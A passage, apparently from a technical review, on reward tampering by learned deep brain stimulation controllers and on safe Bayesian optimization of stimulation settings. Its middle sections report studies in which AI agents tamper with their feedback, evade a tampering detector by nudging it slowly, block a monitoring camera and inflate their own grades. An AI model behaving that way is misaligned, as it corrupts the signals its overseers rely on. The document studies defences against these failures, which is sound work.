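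For a stimulator, suppose that the reading $y$ is the real beta $x$ plus a distortion $d$ that depends on the stimulation $u$. A model of the distortion, $\hat d$, lets the designer subtract it:

$$y = x + d(u), \qquad \hat{x} = y - \hat{d}(u), \qquad r = -\hat{x}$$

If pattern B only disturbs the amplifier, its distortion is −3. Correcting for this gives an estimate of 10 and a reward of −10, so the controller chooses pattern A. If the model leaves out the distortion, the estimate is 7 and the controller chooses B, as before.

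The correction is hard to get right because a recording made during stimulation contains only the sum of the real beta signal and the distortion. A real fall of 3 in beta looks the same as a distortion of −3. Readings taken just after the pulses stop can help, since the artefact stops with them, but a real effect may also fade quickly.

Researchers have built parts of such a model for other purposes. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (2018) describes brain-computer interfaces that estimate the intended position, velocity and acceleration of a hand. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. The estimate controls a virtual arm and is not used as a reward. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) presents models that predict how neural activity will respond to optogenetic stimulation, which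 uses light to drive genetically modified neurons. It reports evidence that the response depends on the tissue's activity at the time, so one fixed correction for each pulse pattern would probably miss part of the effect.

*Delayed closed-loop neurostimulation for the treatment of pathological brain rhythms* (2023) takes a simpler approach. It treats the signal as resting activity plus a response to the stimulation, and fits a linear model that could be made separately for each patient. The model is useful for designing a controller but would not supply a reward. The resting part is by definition the activity without stimulation, so scoring it alone would not reward treatment, and scoring the sum would reward artefact as well.

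A controller scored on a perfect estimate of beta would still be rewarded for choosing pattern B if B really lowers beta in the tissue, so the designer would have to estimate the symptom instead. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent the task only if some of those observations show how the task is going. A model trained on brain recordings alone gets no information about whether the patient moves better, so it cannot learn that B leaves the slowness in place. Its training data would need to include sessions in which somebody measured movement under B or a very similar pattern.

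### Judging one action while delivering another

Sometimes the reward comes from a person whom the system can influence. For this case, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The system carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. Training uses only the supervisor's approval of $k$.

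Suppose a patient, thinking clearly, would rate pattern A at 6 and pattern B at 3, but receiving B is so pleasant that it raises their next rating by 5, whichever pattern they are rating. If they rate the pattern they have just received, A gets 6 and B gets 8. Now suppose the controller delivers each pattern half the time and asks the patient to rate a pattern chosen independently of the one delivered. Each pattern then gets the extra 5 points half the time, so A averages 8.5 and B averages 5.5, which restores the true gap of 3.

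In general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. If $c$ does not depend on which action the supervisor is judging, it drops out of the average training update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ its adjustable settings.

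Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where a system collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so it can change its score by pushing them. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. A system that learned one step at a time from approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, and decoupling reduced this to 6%. A system trained on the true rewards, which gained nothing by moving the blocks, also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the tampering that remained after decoupling was probably accidental. But the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was much better informed than a clinician's would be.

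A more obvious remedy is to train a detector and penalize the tampering it finds. In the same experiment, a detector worked well on a system that had not trained against it. A system that had trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. If a designer adds an artefact penalty to a stimulator's reward, training will probably favour artefacts that the penalty misses.

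Decoupling doesn't work with a reward computed from the brain signal. The beta reading after pattern A reflects pattern A, and nobody can record what beta would have been under pattern B at the same moment. The method needs a judge who can assess a pattern without delivering it. A clinician could realistically approve whole stimulation programs at a visit, but not every choice made by a controller that acts every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. Decoupling also wouldn't help if the clinician had no idea what pattern B does to movement.

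Decoupling also fails when an action raises approval of itself in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and stimulation that leaves a person wanting more of it seems a clear case. In the example above, suppose that receiving B adds 8 points to the patient's rating of B and nothing to their rating of A. If the controller delivers B a fraction $p$ of the time, B's average rating is $3+8p$, which exceeds A's rating of 6 when $p$ is greater than three eighths. A controller that rarely delivers B at first would therefore stay with A. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling often works for this reason, but they have not proved it.

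### Language models that grade themselves

An experiment on language models isolates what happens when a system controls its own score. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence. They scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds, in one of three conditions:

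- **Control:** the reward was the externally measured accuracy.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while its accuracy was about 0.05. Both were about 0.20 in the Control condition. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a system can tamper while doing its task.

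The model wrote a grade in both the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of using that grade as the reward. For summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward (Selfgrade) and by about 0.55 when it wasn't (Honest). Decoupling the reward from the grade therefore removed the incentive but left a good deal of overconfidence. Some of that 0.55 may come from the scale, because even a good summary often overlaps only partly with the reference. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the Honest grades showed little or no inflation.

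These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and writing a high grade is about the simplest form of tampering. A stimulator can't set its reading to any value it likes. The remedy is even harder to transfer to stimulators. Africa and Ting could ignore the self-grade because they had the right answers and could score every round against them, but a stimulator's designer doesn't have a right answer to check against every two seconds.

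### Short planning horizons

Some tampering takes preparation, and a system trained only on its next reward gains nothing by preparing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build on this. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The system maximizes only the immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

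$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the step and $r^A$ is the forecast. Any long-term planning therefore has to come from plans the overseer already thinks are good.

In one of their tests, a system earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in. With a long horizon, the system learns to block the camera with one box and then push both in. With a horizon of one step, it pushes in a single box, as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that a neural network version cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with ones learned from examples. The best run still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs had a few thousand training steps at most, compared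 with about a million in the original, so the absence of cheating may just mean that the system had learned very little.

A stimulator with a short horizon would not gain from influencing a clinician's decision next month, but it would still gain from anything that suppresses the signal immediately, as Pattern B does by earning −7 in the same step in which the controller delivers it. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and a proof by Africa and Ting supports this. If one action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$, tampering earns at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ more, however little weight the system gives to the future. In the apple world, the short-sighted systems tampered whenever the blocks lay on their way to the apples, and an implant always has the means of tampering available.

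Choosing the step length doesn't solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too short for any unacceptable effect to occur within it, and no longer than the overseer can judge accurately. But pulses can suppress beta activity long before the patient's slowness settles, so a step short enough to exclude the suppression is far too short for anyone to judge whether the patient has improved.

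A short horizon can also make matters worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins attention now but loses trust later, a loss that only a system with a long horizon would take into account. Similarly, if a controller is rewarded for lowering a signal, a short horizon would favor stimulation that lowers it for a minute and then raises it for the next hour. In the invented case of the elated patient, a controller with a one-day horizon would keep the patient on the strong setting even once elated, because that setting gives a higher reward that day.

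The forecast $r^A$ is more promising than the short horizon. Pattern B scores one point higher than A on the signal, so the controller will choose A if the clinician's forecast favours A by more than one point. A cautious clinician might give every unfamiliar pattern a low forecast, which would also exclude those that work. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar drawback.

The forecast must not depend on the actual results of the system's actions. In another test of MONA, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and ordinary training produced rewrites that hinted at nationality through their tone. MONA prevented these hints, but they came back when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make. A clinician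 who looks at the beta trace before approving a program makes a similar mistake, because the approval then depends on the reading that pattern B corrupts. Approval based on a separate examination of the patient is less exposed to this problem, though anything that biases the examination would still affect the approval.

Some neural controllers have short horizons, though their designers chose them for efficiency. One example is the bandit that Gupta and colleagues ran on a simulated brain, which still held beta below the healthy level despite its short horizon. *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Hsu, Gao and Pajic, 2024) describes a bandit that also considers the current beta power when choosing the stimulation frequency.

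### No credit through a forbidden route

Path-specific objectives allow the system to affect a sensitive part of the world but give it no credit for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call that part the delicate state. It is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training scores each action as

$$R(s,\ \bar z)$$

where $s$ is the rest of the world after the action and $\bar z$ is the value the delicate state would have had under some default action.

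One example is a robot fetching ice cream. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot could push them into the river. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, training scores the short route as though the person were still standing there. Pushing them therefore earns no extra reward, and the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route, which shows that it can respond to the delicate state without having an incentive to change it.

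In a stimulator, the designer could exclude from the score any effect that the pulses have on the recording without passing through the brain. The score would then use the reading that the device would have recorded without artefact. Calculating that reading means subtracting $\hat d(u)$ again, which needs the same model. Farquhar and colleagues warn that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify effects along one path, so the designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions. Hardware can also weaken the direct route from pulses to recording. *WAND* (2017) describes a wireless device that removes stimulation artefacts in real time while beta power in the motor cortex controls stimulation of the neighbouring premotor cortex. Removing artefacts is only a partial safeguard, because the controller could still score well by suppressing the brain signal without helping the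 patient.

Forbidding a route cannot separate A from B if both lower real beta. Both then act through the brain state, so blocking that route would also remove the credit for treatment. No choice of permitted routes through the existing diagram can reward symptom relief itself, because the symptom has no arrow leading to the reward. The designer would have to add a measurement of the symptom, or divide the brain state into a part that produces the symptom and a part that doesn't, but current knowledge of beta does not allow that division.

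Removing the controller's incentive to change the delicate state doesn't prevent it from changing that state. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends articles, and treated users' preferences as the delicate state. Their method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. They therefore require the delicate state to be stable, or unlikely to come to harm unless something is pushing it there. The brain is unlikely to meet this requirement, because months of stimulation may reorganize it.

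### Which pattern wins

The table gives the controller's choice in two versions of the example. In the first, B only disturbs the recording. In the second, B really lowers beta but still leaves the symptom at 10.

| Principle | B disturbs the recording | B lowers real beta |
|---|---|---|
| Today's reward function | B | B |
| Estimated beta | A, if the model includes the disturbance | B |
| Estimated symptom | A, if the model has learned B's effect on the symptom | A, on the same condition |
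| Decoupled approval | A, if the judge knows that B doesn't help | A, on the same condition |
| One-step horizon | B | B |
| One-step horizon with a forecast | A, if the forecast favours A by more than one point | A, on the same condition |
| No credit for artefact | A, if the model includes the disturbance | B |

In the right-hand column, A wins only where somebody brings in knowledge of the symptom. Changing how training uses the signal is never enough.

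Of these safeguards, only fixed reward functions and one-step horizons have been used in neural controllers, and neither changes the outcome here. Neural engineers also estimate hidden states and model the response to stimulation, but the examples above do this for decoding, prediction or control, not to protect a reward. Decoupled approval, MONA and path-specific objectives were tested in simulated worlds or on language models, so the case for using them in stimulators still rests on argument rather than experiment.

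## Limiting and exploring stimulation safely

A controller with no incentive to tamper can still harm a patient while it learns, because it has to try settings before anyone knows how they affect that patient. Designers can reduce this risk by setting fixed limits that the learning program cannot change. They can also have the program start from settings the patient already tolerates and move away from them gradually.

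### Fixed limits

Too much charge in a pulse can damage tissue and corrode the electrode. *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation* gives the two usual measures. Charge per phase is the current multiplied by the time it flows in one direction, and charge density is that charge divided by the contact's surface area. *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model* puts the conservative upper limit for clinical DBS at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre per phase and gives the area of a clinical contact as 0.06 square centimetres.

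A pulse of 3 milliamperes lasting 60 microseconds delivers 0.18 microcoulombs. Its charge density is 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a tenth of the limit. At that pulse width, the current would have to rise to 30 milliamperes to reach the limit, far more than patients tolerate. But if the controller can widen the pulse to 450 microseconds, 4 milliamperes is enough to reach it. The device therefore has to check current and pulse width together.

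Engineers often estimate the boundary with Shannon's equation,

$$\log D = k - \log Q$$

where $D$ is the charge density, $Q$ is the charge per phase in microcoulombs, and $k$ is a constant between 1.5 and 2.0. For a DBS contact this gives a limit of about 23 when $k$ is 1.5 and 41 when it is 2.0, so the usual figure of 30 lies in between. According to *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode*, the equation models flat platinum discs on the surface of the brain and does not carry over directly to every electrode or tissue. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* adds that it leaves out pulse width, electrode geometry and contact material. It also has no term for frequency. A controller that goes from 130 to 180 pulses a second delivers 38% more charge per second, and the equation gives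 the same answer.

Pulses also need to be charge-balanced, meaning that each one reverses its current to recover the charge it delivered. *Postsurgical Pathologies Associated with Intradural Electrical Stimulation in the Central Nervous System* explains that this keeps the tissue electrically neutral overall. If even 1% of each 0.18-microcoulomb pulse stayed behind and nothing else discharged it, stimulation at 130 Hz would leave about 20,000 microcoulombs in the tissue in a day. A controller that only picks the amplitude cannot upset the balance, but one that shapes the waveform could, so the pulse generator should enforce charge balance.

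In practice, the amplitude ceiling is the main safeguard, because side effects usually appear long before tissue damage. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* describes how researchers set this ceiling for closed-loop stimulation during memory tasks. They raised the current in steps of 0.5 milliamperes while a neurologist watched for afterdischarges, which are bursts of abnormal activity that outlast the pulses. They stopped at 1.5 milliamperes for electrodes deep in the brain and 3.5 milliamperes for those on its surface.

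Seizures can still occur below the ceiling. The Picower Institute's *Study assesses seizure risk from stimulating thalamus* reports that thalamic stimulation in awake mice sometimes caused them even at low currents. The edge of the allowed range needs particular care, because an optimizer may spend a lot of time there. In the simulations in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, standard search methods tested the edges too often when stimulation had only a small effect, as is usual in neurology and psychiatry.

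A rate limit caps how fast the current can change. With a limit of 0.1 milliamperes per second, for example, a controller that acts every two seconds can change the current by at most 0.2 milliamperes per action. That gives the patient or a clinician time to object, and it rules out most of the rapid on-off patterns that could disturb the recording. It would also rule out some useful treatments, such as stimulation timed to each step as a patient walks, where the current has to change within half a second.

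The device also needs settings to fall back on when the sensor fails, the reading leaves its usual range or the patient presses a button. Settings the clinician has already approved are usually better than no stimulation, since switching off can bring symptoms back. However, the device should stop stimulating immediately if a muscle contracts painfully. The fallback trigger should run separately from the learning program so that training cannot weaken it.

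### Safe Bayesian optimization, step by step

Inside these limits there may still be hundreds of settings, and some of them will be unpleasant or dangerous for a particular patient. Bayesian optimization is a way of finding a good setting in few tests. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to pick the next test. The ordinary version will happily test a harmful setting to learn from it. The safe version works like this:

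1. **Start from settings already known to be safe.** For an implant these could be the ones the patient uses now.
2. **Model benefit and side effects separately.** The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives every setting $x$ a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The true score should lie between $\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$ and $\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$, where a larger $\beta$ means more caution.
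3. **Work out the safe set.** A setting belongs to it if even the pessimistic estimate of its side effects stays within the limit.
4. **Choose the next test from the safe set.** The program can test a setting near the edge, to find out whether the set can grow, or one that looks likely to give more benefit.
5. **Update both models and repeat.**

In the earliest version of the method, which lacked the separation in step 2, "safe" meant that performance stayed above a minimum. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the method to several safety limits separate from performance and tested it on a flying drone. A stimulator needs separate limits because the setting that best relieves a tremor might also make speech unintelligible.

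For step 3, the program needs to know how quickly side effects can worsen between one setting and the next. Let $u(x)$ be the highest plausible side-effect score at a setting in the current safe set, $h$ the limit, and $L$ the most the score can rise per unit of distance. Another setting $x'$ is safe if

$$u(x) + L\,|x'-x| \le h$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the side-effect score is at most 2.5 at 2.0 milliamperes, the limit is 5, and the score rises by at most 2 per milliampere. The score can rise by another 2.5 before it reaches the limit, which takes at least 1.25 more milliamperes, so every setting up to 3.25 is safe. The clinic could test 2.4, where the model predicts the most relief, or 3.2, where a good result would extend the safe range. If it keeps extending the range, the search might go as follows.

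| Current tested (mA) | Side-effect score is at most | Safe up to (mA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The steps get shorter as the score approaches the limit. If the method's assumptions hold, there is a high probability that no test in the whole sequence will break the limit.

Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the search can find only the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point, which may not be the best overall. This is unlikely to matter much when only one amplitude is being adjusted, since side effects mostly get worse as the current rises. With many contacts, however, an excellent pattern could lie beyond a group of harmful ones, and the search would never reach it.

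### Two trials in the spinal cord

The longest human tests of this approach have been in the spinal cord. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt, an algorithm that first expands the safe set and then looks for the most effective setting. One practical reason for separating the stages is that during the first, staff can ask the patient only about comfort and don't have to measure benefit as well.

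The team used the algorithm to help a patient with tetraplegia grip with the hand. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose which of 32 electrode contacts to use, while the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had found.

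This is encouraging for safety, though Sui and colleagues don't say who rated each pattern. The comparison with the physicians is weaker. The method assumes the patient's condition stays the same, but ten weeks of gripping practice could by itself improve grip, and the results show the physicians' best choice as a fixed line.

StageOpt becomes impractical when there are too many settings to compare one by one. For such cases, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, compressed the stimulation patterns into a simpler description that roughly preserves the distances between them, and searched only a small region around the best safe pattern found so far. The region grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures, and an unsafe test counts as a failure.

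The patient had paraplegia and a 16-contact electrode array over the spinal cord. The aim was to activate one leg muscle at a time. After 132 initial trials with settings from ordinary therapy, the team ran 504 more over a month, and the algorithm chose 441 of them. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. The patient and the therapists scored safety. They rated three of the algorithm's choices as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury.

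Three in 441 is a good record, but little of it is due to the algorithm's guarantee. The method of Wei and colleagues admits a setting if the optimistic estimate is acceptable, whereas StageOpt requires the pessimistic estimate to be acceptable. With a side-effect limit of 5 and a prediction of 6 give or take 2, their method would allow the test, because the true score could be as low as 4. They report using $\beta=2$ in all their experiments, which by their own formula guarantees only about a 2% chance that a given setting is safe. On artificial test problems, roughly one choice in five was unsafe. The patient probably did better because the researchers had already restricted the algorithm to patterns that made clinical sense, and they warn that it could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

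### Tests in deep brain stimulation

In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022), Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues tested a safe search for stimulation settings in people who already had DBS for Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, the patient rated side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and the program chose the next contact and voltage. In ten patients, a clinician set the maximum voltage for each contact beforehand. In seven, including two from the first group, the program had to find the limits itself.

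The search started at 1 volt on each of the four contacts and could never exceed 5 volts. The researchers took a shortcut by not using a figure for how fast side effects could worsen. This makes the search expand more aggressively, so they capped each increase. With a single active contact, the voltage could rise by at most 1 volt if the patient had felt nothing, by at most 0.5 volts after a mild side effect, and not at all after a moderate or severe one. Staff could also shut the stimulation off quickly or override the program.

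The search took an average of 17.7 settings when the program found its own limits and 15.1 when a clinician supplied them. An earlier system, tested in different patients, worked through a fixed grid and needed about 25. The program's best settings reduced tremor about as much as the patients' usual ones, but both patient and examiner knew which setting was on during the final comparison. Of the seven patients in the second group, three preferred the program's setting, one preferred the usual one and three had no preference.

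Two of the 15 patients had worse tremor on the program's setting than on their own setting, although the program's setting was good for the movements it had measured. Sarikhani and colleagues think the tremor was worse because those patients shook most when writing or drawing spirals, which the program had not tested.

Animal experiments allow a stricter test because researchers can find out where harm begins. In *SAFE-OPT* (2024), too much stimulation impaired spatial memory in rats. The safe algorithm found a high amplitude that left memory intact without choosing any amplitude above the animal's threshold, and it needed about as many tests as an ordinary search. Other studies have used only simulations. Cooper and Netoff (2022), in *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, used an artificial patient response and eventually aim to find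 settings that help walking. Schrum, Connolly and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization*, built simulated brains from the data of six rats and trained a program in advance to choose informative tests. They report a 97% chance of ending in a safe state, which would be too low for a patient if the other 3% included seizures.

### Learning away from the patient

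Another way to reduce the risk is to do most of the learning before the patient receives any new stimulation. *Coprocessor Actor Critic* (Pan, Schrum and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for people who have trouble moving after a stroke. Reaching for a cup takes much the same arm movement in everyone, so a program can use a simulator of the human body to learn which movements are useful. It still has to learn from the patient how their brain responds to stimulation, because that differs from person to person.

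In a given situation $s$, such as the current position of the arm, the program picks the stimulation

$$\bar a^* = \arg\max_{\bar a}\; Q\big(s,\ \hat F(s,\bar a)\big)$$

where $\hat F$ predicts the movement that stimulation $\bar a$ will produce in this patient, and $Q$ is the value of that movement, learned in the simulator. After each attempt the program improves $\hat F$. It also corrects $Q$, because an injured brain may be unable to produce some of the movements that looked valuable.

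Pan and colleagues allowed only 25 attempts because a real stroke patient would tire. Within that limit, the program learned useful stimulation for a simulated injured brain. A standard method eventually did as well but typically needed twice as many attempts. The advantage was clearest for positioning the fingers. For simple reaching, another method that also builds a model did about equally well.

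The reward here is based on movement in the world, so stimulation that only changes a brain signal would earn no reward, which is an advantage over a reward based on beta. But the "patient" was a computer model with the same simulated body the program had trained on, and a real body would differ. Pan and colleagues also state that they have not guaranteed safety during the part of learning that involves the patient.

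Offline learning, which the Duke researchers used, replaces the simulator with recordings of real sessions. These recordings are more realistic than any simulator, but they contain no information about settings that nobody tried, and a program may overrate such a setting because nothing in the data contradicts it. Testing small changes in the clinic gives real results for the individual patient, but a few hours of testing covers very few settings, and each one carries some risk. A sensible order is to discard bad candidates in a simulator, use recordings to narrow the rest, and test what remains in small steps with a clinician present.

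### Where the guarantee fails

The promise that no test will break the limit depends on assumptions that a brain may not satisfy.

Harm can appear after a setting has been scored. Sarikhani and colleagues waited 10 seconds after each change before they tested the tremor. That is long enough for tingling and muscle contractions to appear, but not for a low mood that develops over days. If the side-effect score at 3.0 milliamperes is 2 after twenty seconds and 6 an hour later, the program records a 2. With the slope from the earlier example, it then classifies everything up to 4.5 milliamperes as safe, including settings it hasn't tested. This risk is especially high in psychiatric treatment. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) report in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* that clinicians now leave weeks between changes of setting. They propose a measure that could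 assess a setting in seconds to minutes. This would speed up the search, but slow harms would have to be detected another way.

**A safe setting can become unsafe as the brain changes.** In the formal version of StageOpt, the safe set can only grow, so a setting stays in it even if the patient later becomes more sensitive. Medication can make a patient more sensitive within a day. In the study by Sarikhani and colleagues, patients stopped their tremor or Parkinson's drugs at least 12 hours before the session so that the drugs would not confound the results. A voltage that is comfortable off medication might cause involuntary movements once the next dose takes effect. Berkenkamp and colleagues let their drone's safe settings depend on its flying speed, and a designer could similarly let a stimulator's safe settings depend on medication. For slower changes, the program could give results less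 weight as they age, and retest.

**The smoothness assumption can be wrong.** If the side-effect score in the example could rise by 4 per milliampere and not 2, the safe range would end at about 2.6, and a test at 3.25 could score 7.5. Sui and colleagues admit that this slope is hard to estimate in real applications. The usual alternative is to rely on the model's error bounds alone, but those need a similar guess. Their formula for the width of the bounds is

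$$\beta_t = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\log(1/\delta))}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in the measurements, $\gamma$ measures how much the tests so far could have revealed, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. $B$ limits how complicated the true response can be, and the designer has to supply it. Fiedler (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, analyses practical safety problems in this family of algorithms and proposes versions that need only the slope. That is an improvement where someone can defend a figure for the slope. A seizure is about the worst case for either approach, since a slight increase in current can be enough to start one.

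**Stimulation can alter the safety signal.** In the DBS study, the patient's own rating determined which settings were safe. If stimulation makes someone elated, they may give a 1 to an effect they would normally give a 3, and the safe set will expand towards settings that dull their judgement. A device that relies on a recorded signal could miss abnormal activity provoked by a change in stimulation if it ignores the recording for a moment after each change. Ratings from a second person help, as in the trial by Wei and colleagues, where therapists also scored safety. Sarikhani and colleagues suggest using sensors to detect muscle contractions, but these would not detect changes in mood.

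### Tampering inside the safe set

Even a perfect safety guarantee would cover only injury. Suppose the invented patterns A and B both have a side-effect score of 1. The limit is 5, so both are in the safe set. If the program measures benefit by the neural signal, it will still choose B, which leaves the symptom at 10, over A, which lowers it to 8.

The expansion stage can make this more likely, because any harmless setting it adds could be another B. Tight limits reduce that chance but may exclude the best treatment.

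The trials so far give little evidence of how often this would happen, because they scored grip, muscle activity or tremor in people, and memory in rats, rather than a brain signal. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, the program likewise chose amplitudes for six rats by how fast they responded. These are good choices of reward, but good results with them are not evidence that the same algorithms would be safe with beta power as the score.

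The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues accepts several limits at once, so a designer could add one that excludes settings that don't relieve the symptom. If the symptom must stay at 9 or below and the search starts from A, B cannot enter the safe set unless the model wrongly predicts that it helps. This limit requires someone to measure the symptom at every setting the program tests. Measuring tremor takes under a minute per setting. Slowness can take half an hour to settle, and at that rate the 18 or so settings in the DBS study would take nine hours and the 564 trials of StageOpt would take 282 hours.

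## Measuring outcomes the controller is not rewarded on

If measuring a symptom at every setting takes too long, designers can leave it out of the search and measure it afterwards as a check. The best example in people is the trial of learned controllers at Duke University. Newer controllers, such as the bandit algorithm that Gupta and colleagues built, have so far run only on simulated brains.

### The Duke trial

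Gao and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of their four patients. Each controller set the current every two seconds. It lost 1 point if beta was then above the threshold, and up to 0.3 points for the current it used. It could lower the current from the clinicians' setting but not raise it above that, and it could not change the frequency or timing of the pulses, so it had little room to find anything like the invented pattern B. Good results from these controllers are therefore less reassuring about a controller with more freedom.

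The earliest recordings came from a program that picked amplitudes at random, between a lower limit that patients could accept and the clinicians' setting. Random choices can't depend on how the patient was doing at the time, so if beta tends to fall after strong stimulation, the stimulation probably caused the fall. Once learned controllers did significantly better than the random one, the team added their sessions to the training data.

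Patients came in monthly and tried two to four learned controllers in a day, for 5 to 20 minutes each. The team ran a session of continuous stimulation between controllers, so that they were less likely to mistake medication wearing off for an effect of the controller. Three measures were not part of the reward. The patient rated each session from 1 to 10. Near the end of the session, the patient also opened and closed one hand as fast as possible for 10 seconds while a motion sensor timed each grasp. A watch classified the patient's tremor once a minute, and the tremor score was the share of the session with at least mild tremor.

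The energy saving of 20 to 55% was significant in every patient. Most comparisons with continuous DBS showed no significant difference in average beta or the three outcomes. Most comparisons with stimulation off did show a significant difference, so the measures could usually detect the complete loss of treatment.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A partial loss of benefit is harder to detect. The first patient had 84 minutes of continuous DBS, or between 5 and 16 sessions, each with one grasp test and one rating. With ten sessions per controller, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 times the standard deviation between sessions. The tremor score was also coarse, since one more minute of tremor in a five-minute session raises it by 20 percentage points.

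All four patients had also taken their Parkinson's medication that day, as they normally do. The medication relieves some of the same symptoms as stimulation, so it could hide a difference between controllers.

Gao and colleagues describe the controllers as non-inferior to continuous DBS. In a clinical trial, that normally means the investigators set a margin in advance and showed that any loss was probably smaller than that margin. Gao and colleagues tested only whether two sets of measurements differed. If patients grasped 3% more slowly with a learned controller, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% slower to 12% faster, the difference wouldn't be significant, but the interval would still include a 10% slowdown, which a patient might mind.

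Battery life would have made longer sessions awkward. The controller ran on a tablet that exchanged data with the implant by Bluetooth, and in tests either the tablet or the implant ran down to 10% charge in under four hours.

### When the reward ranks controllers badly

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Duke, shows more clearly how reward and outcome relate. It reports on six controllers in each of four patients, with more than 100 minutes of testing per controller. The reward was almost the same, with a weight of 0.2 on amplitude instead of 0.3. A single score combines the three outcomes, with half the weight on the patient's rating and a quarter each on grasping and tremor. Higher is better for both the reward and this score.

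| Patient | Best reward | Its outcome | Second-best reward | Its outcome | Outcomes of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −64 | 182 | −81 | 105 | 158 to 187 |
| 1 | −47 | 229 | −86 | 186 | 229 to 240 |
| 2 | −79 | 164 | −81 | 69 | 159 to 166 |
| 3 | −61 | 155 | −84 | 66 | 130 to 143 |

In every patient, the controller with the second-best reward had the worst outcome by a wide margin. Picking the controller with the best reward would have worked reasonably well, but in patient 2 the top two rewards differed by less than two points, so a little noise could have given the worst controller the highest reward.

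The correlation between reward and outcome across the six controllers was negative in all four patients, from −0.28 to −0.60. This result depends heavily on the one bad controller, and without it the correlation is positive in three of the four patients. The paper attributes the negative correlations to the rewards all being penalties while the outcomes are all positive numbers, but that can't be the reason, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the correlation unchanged.

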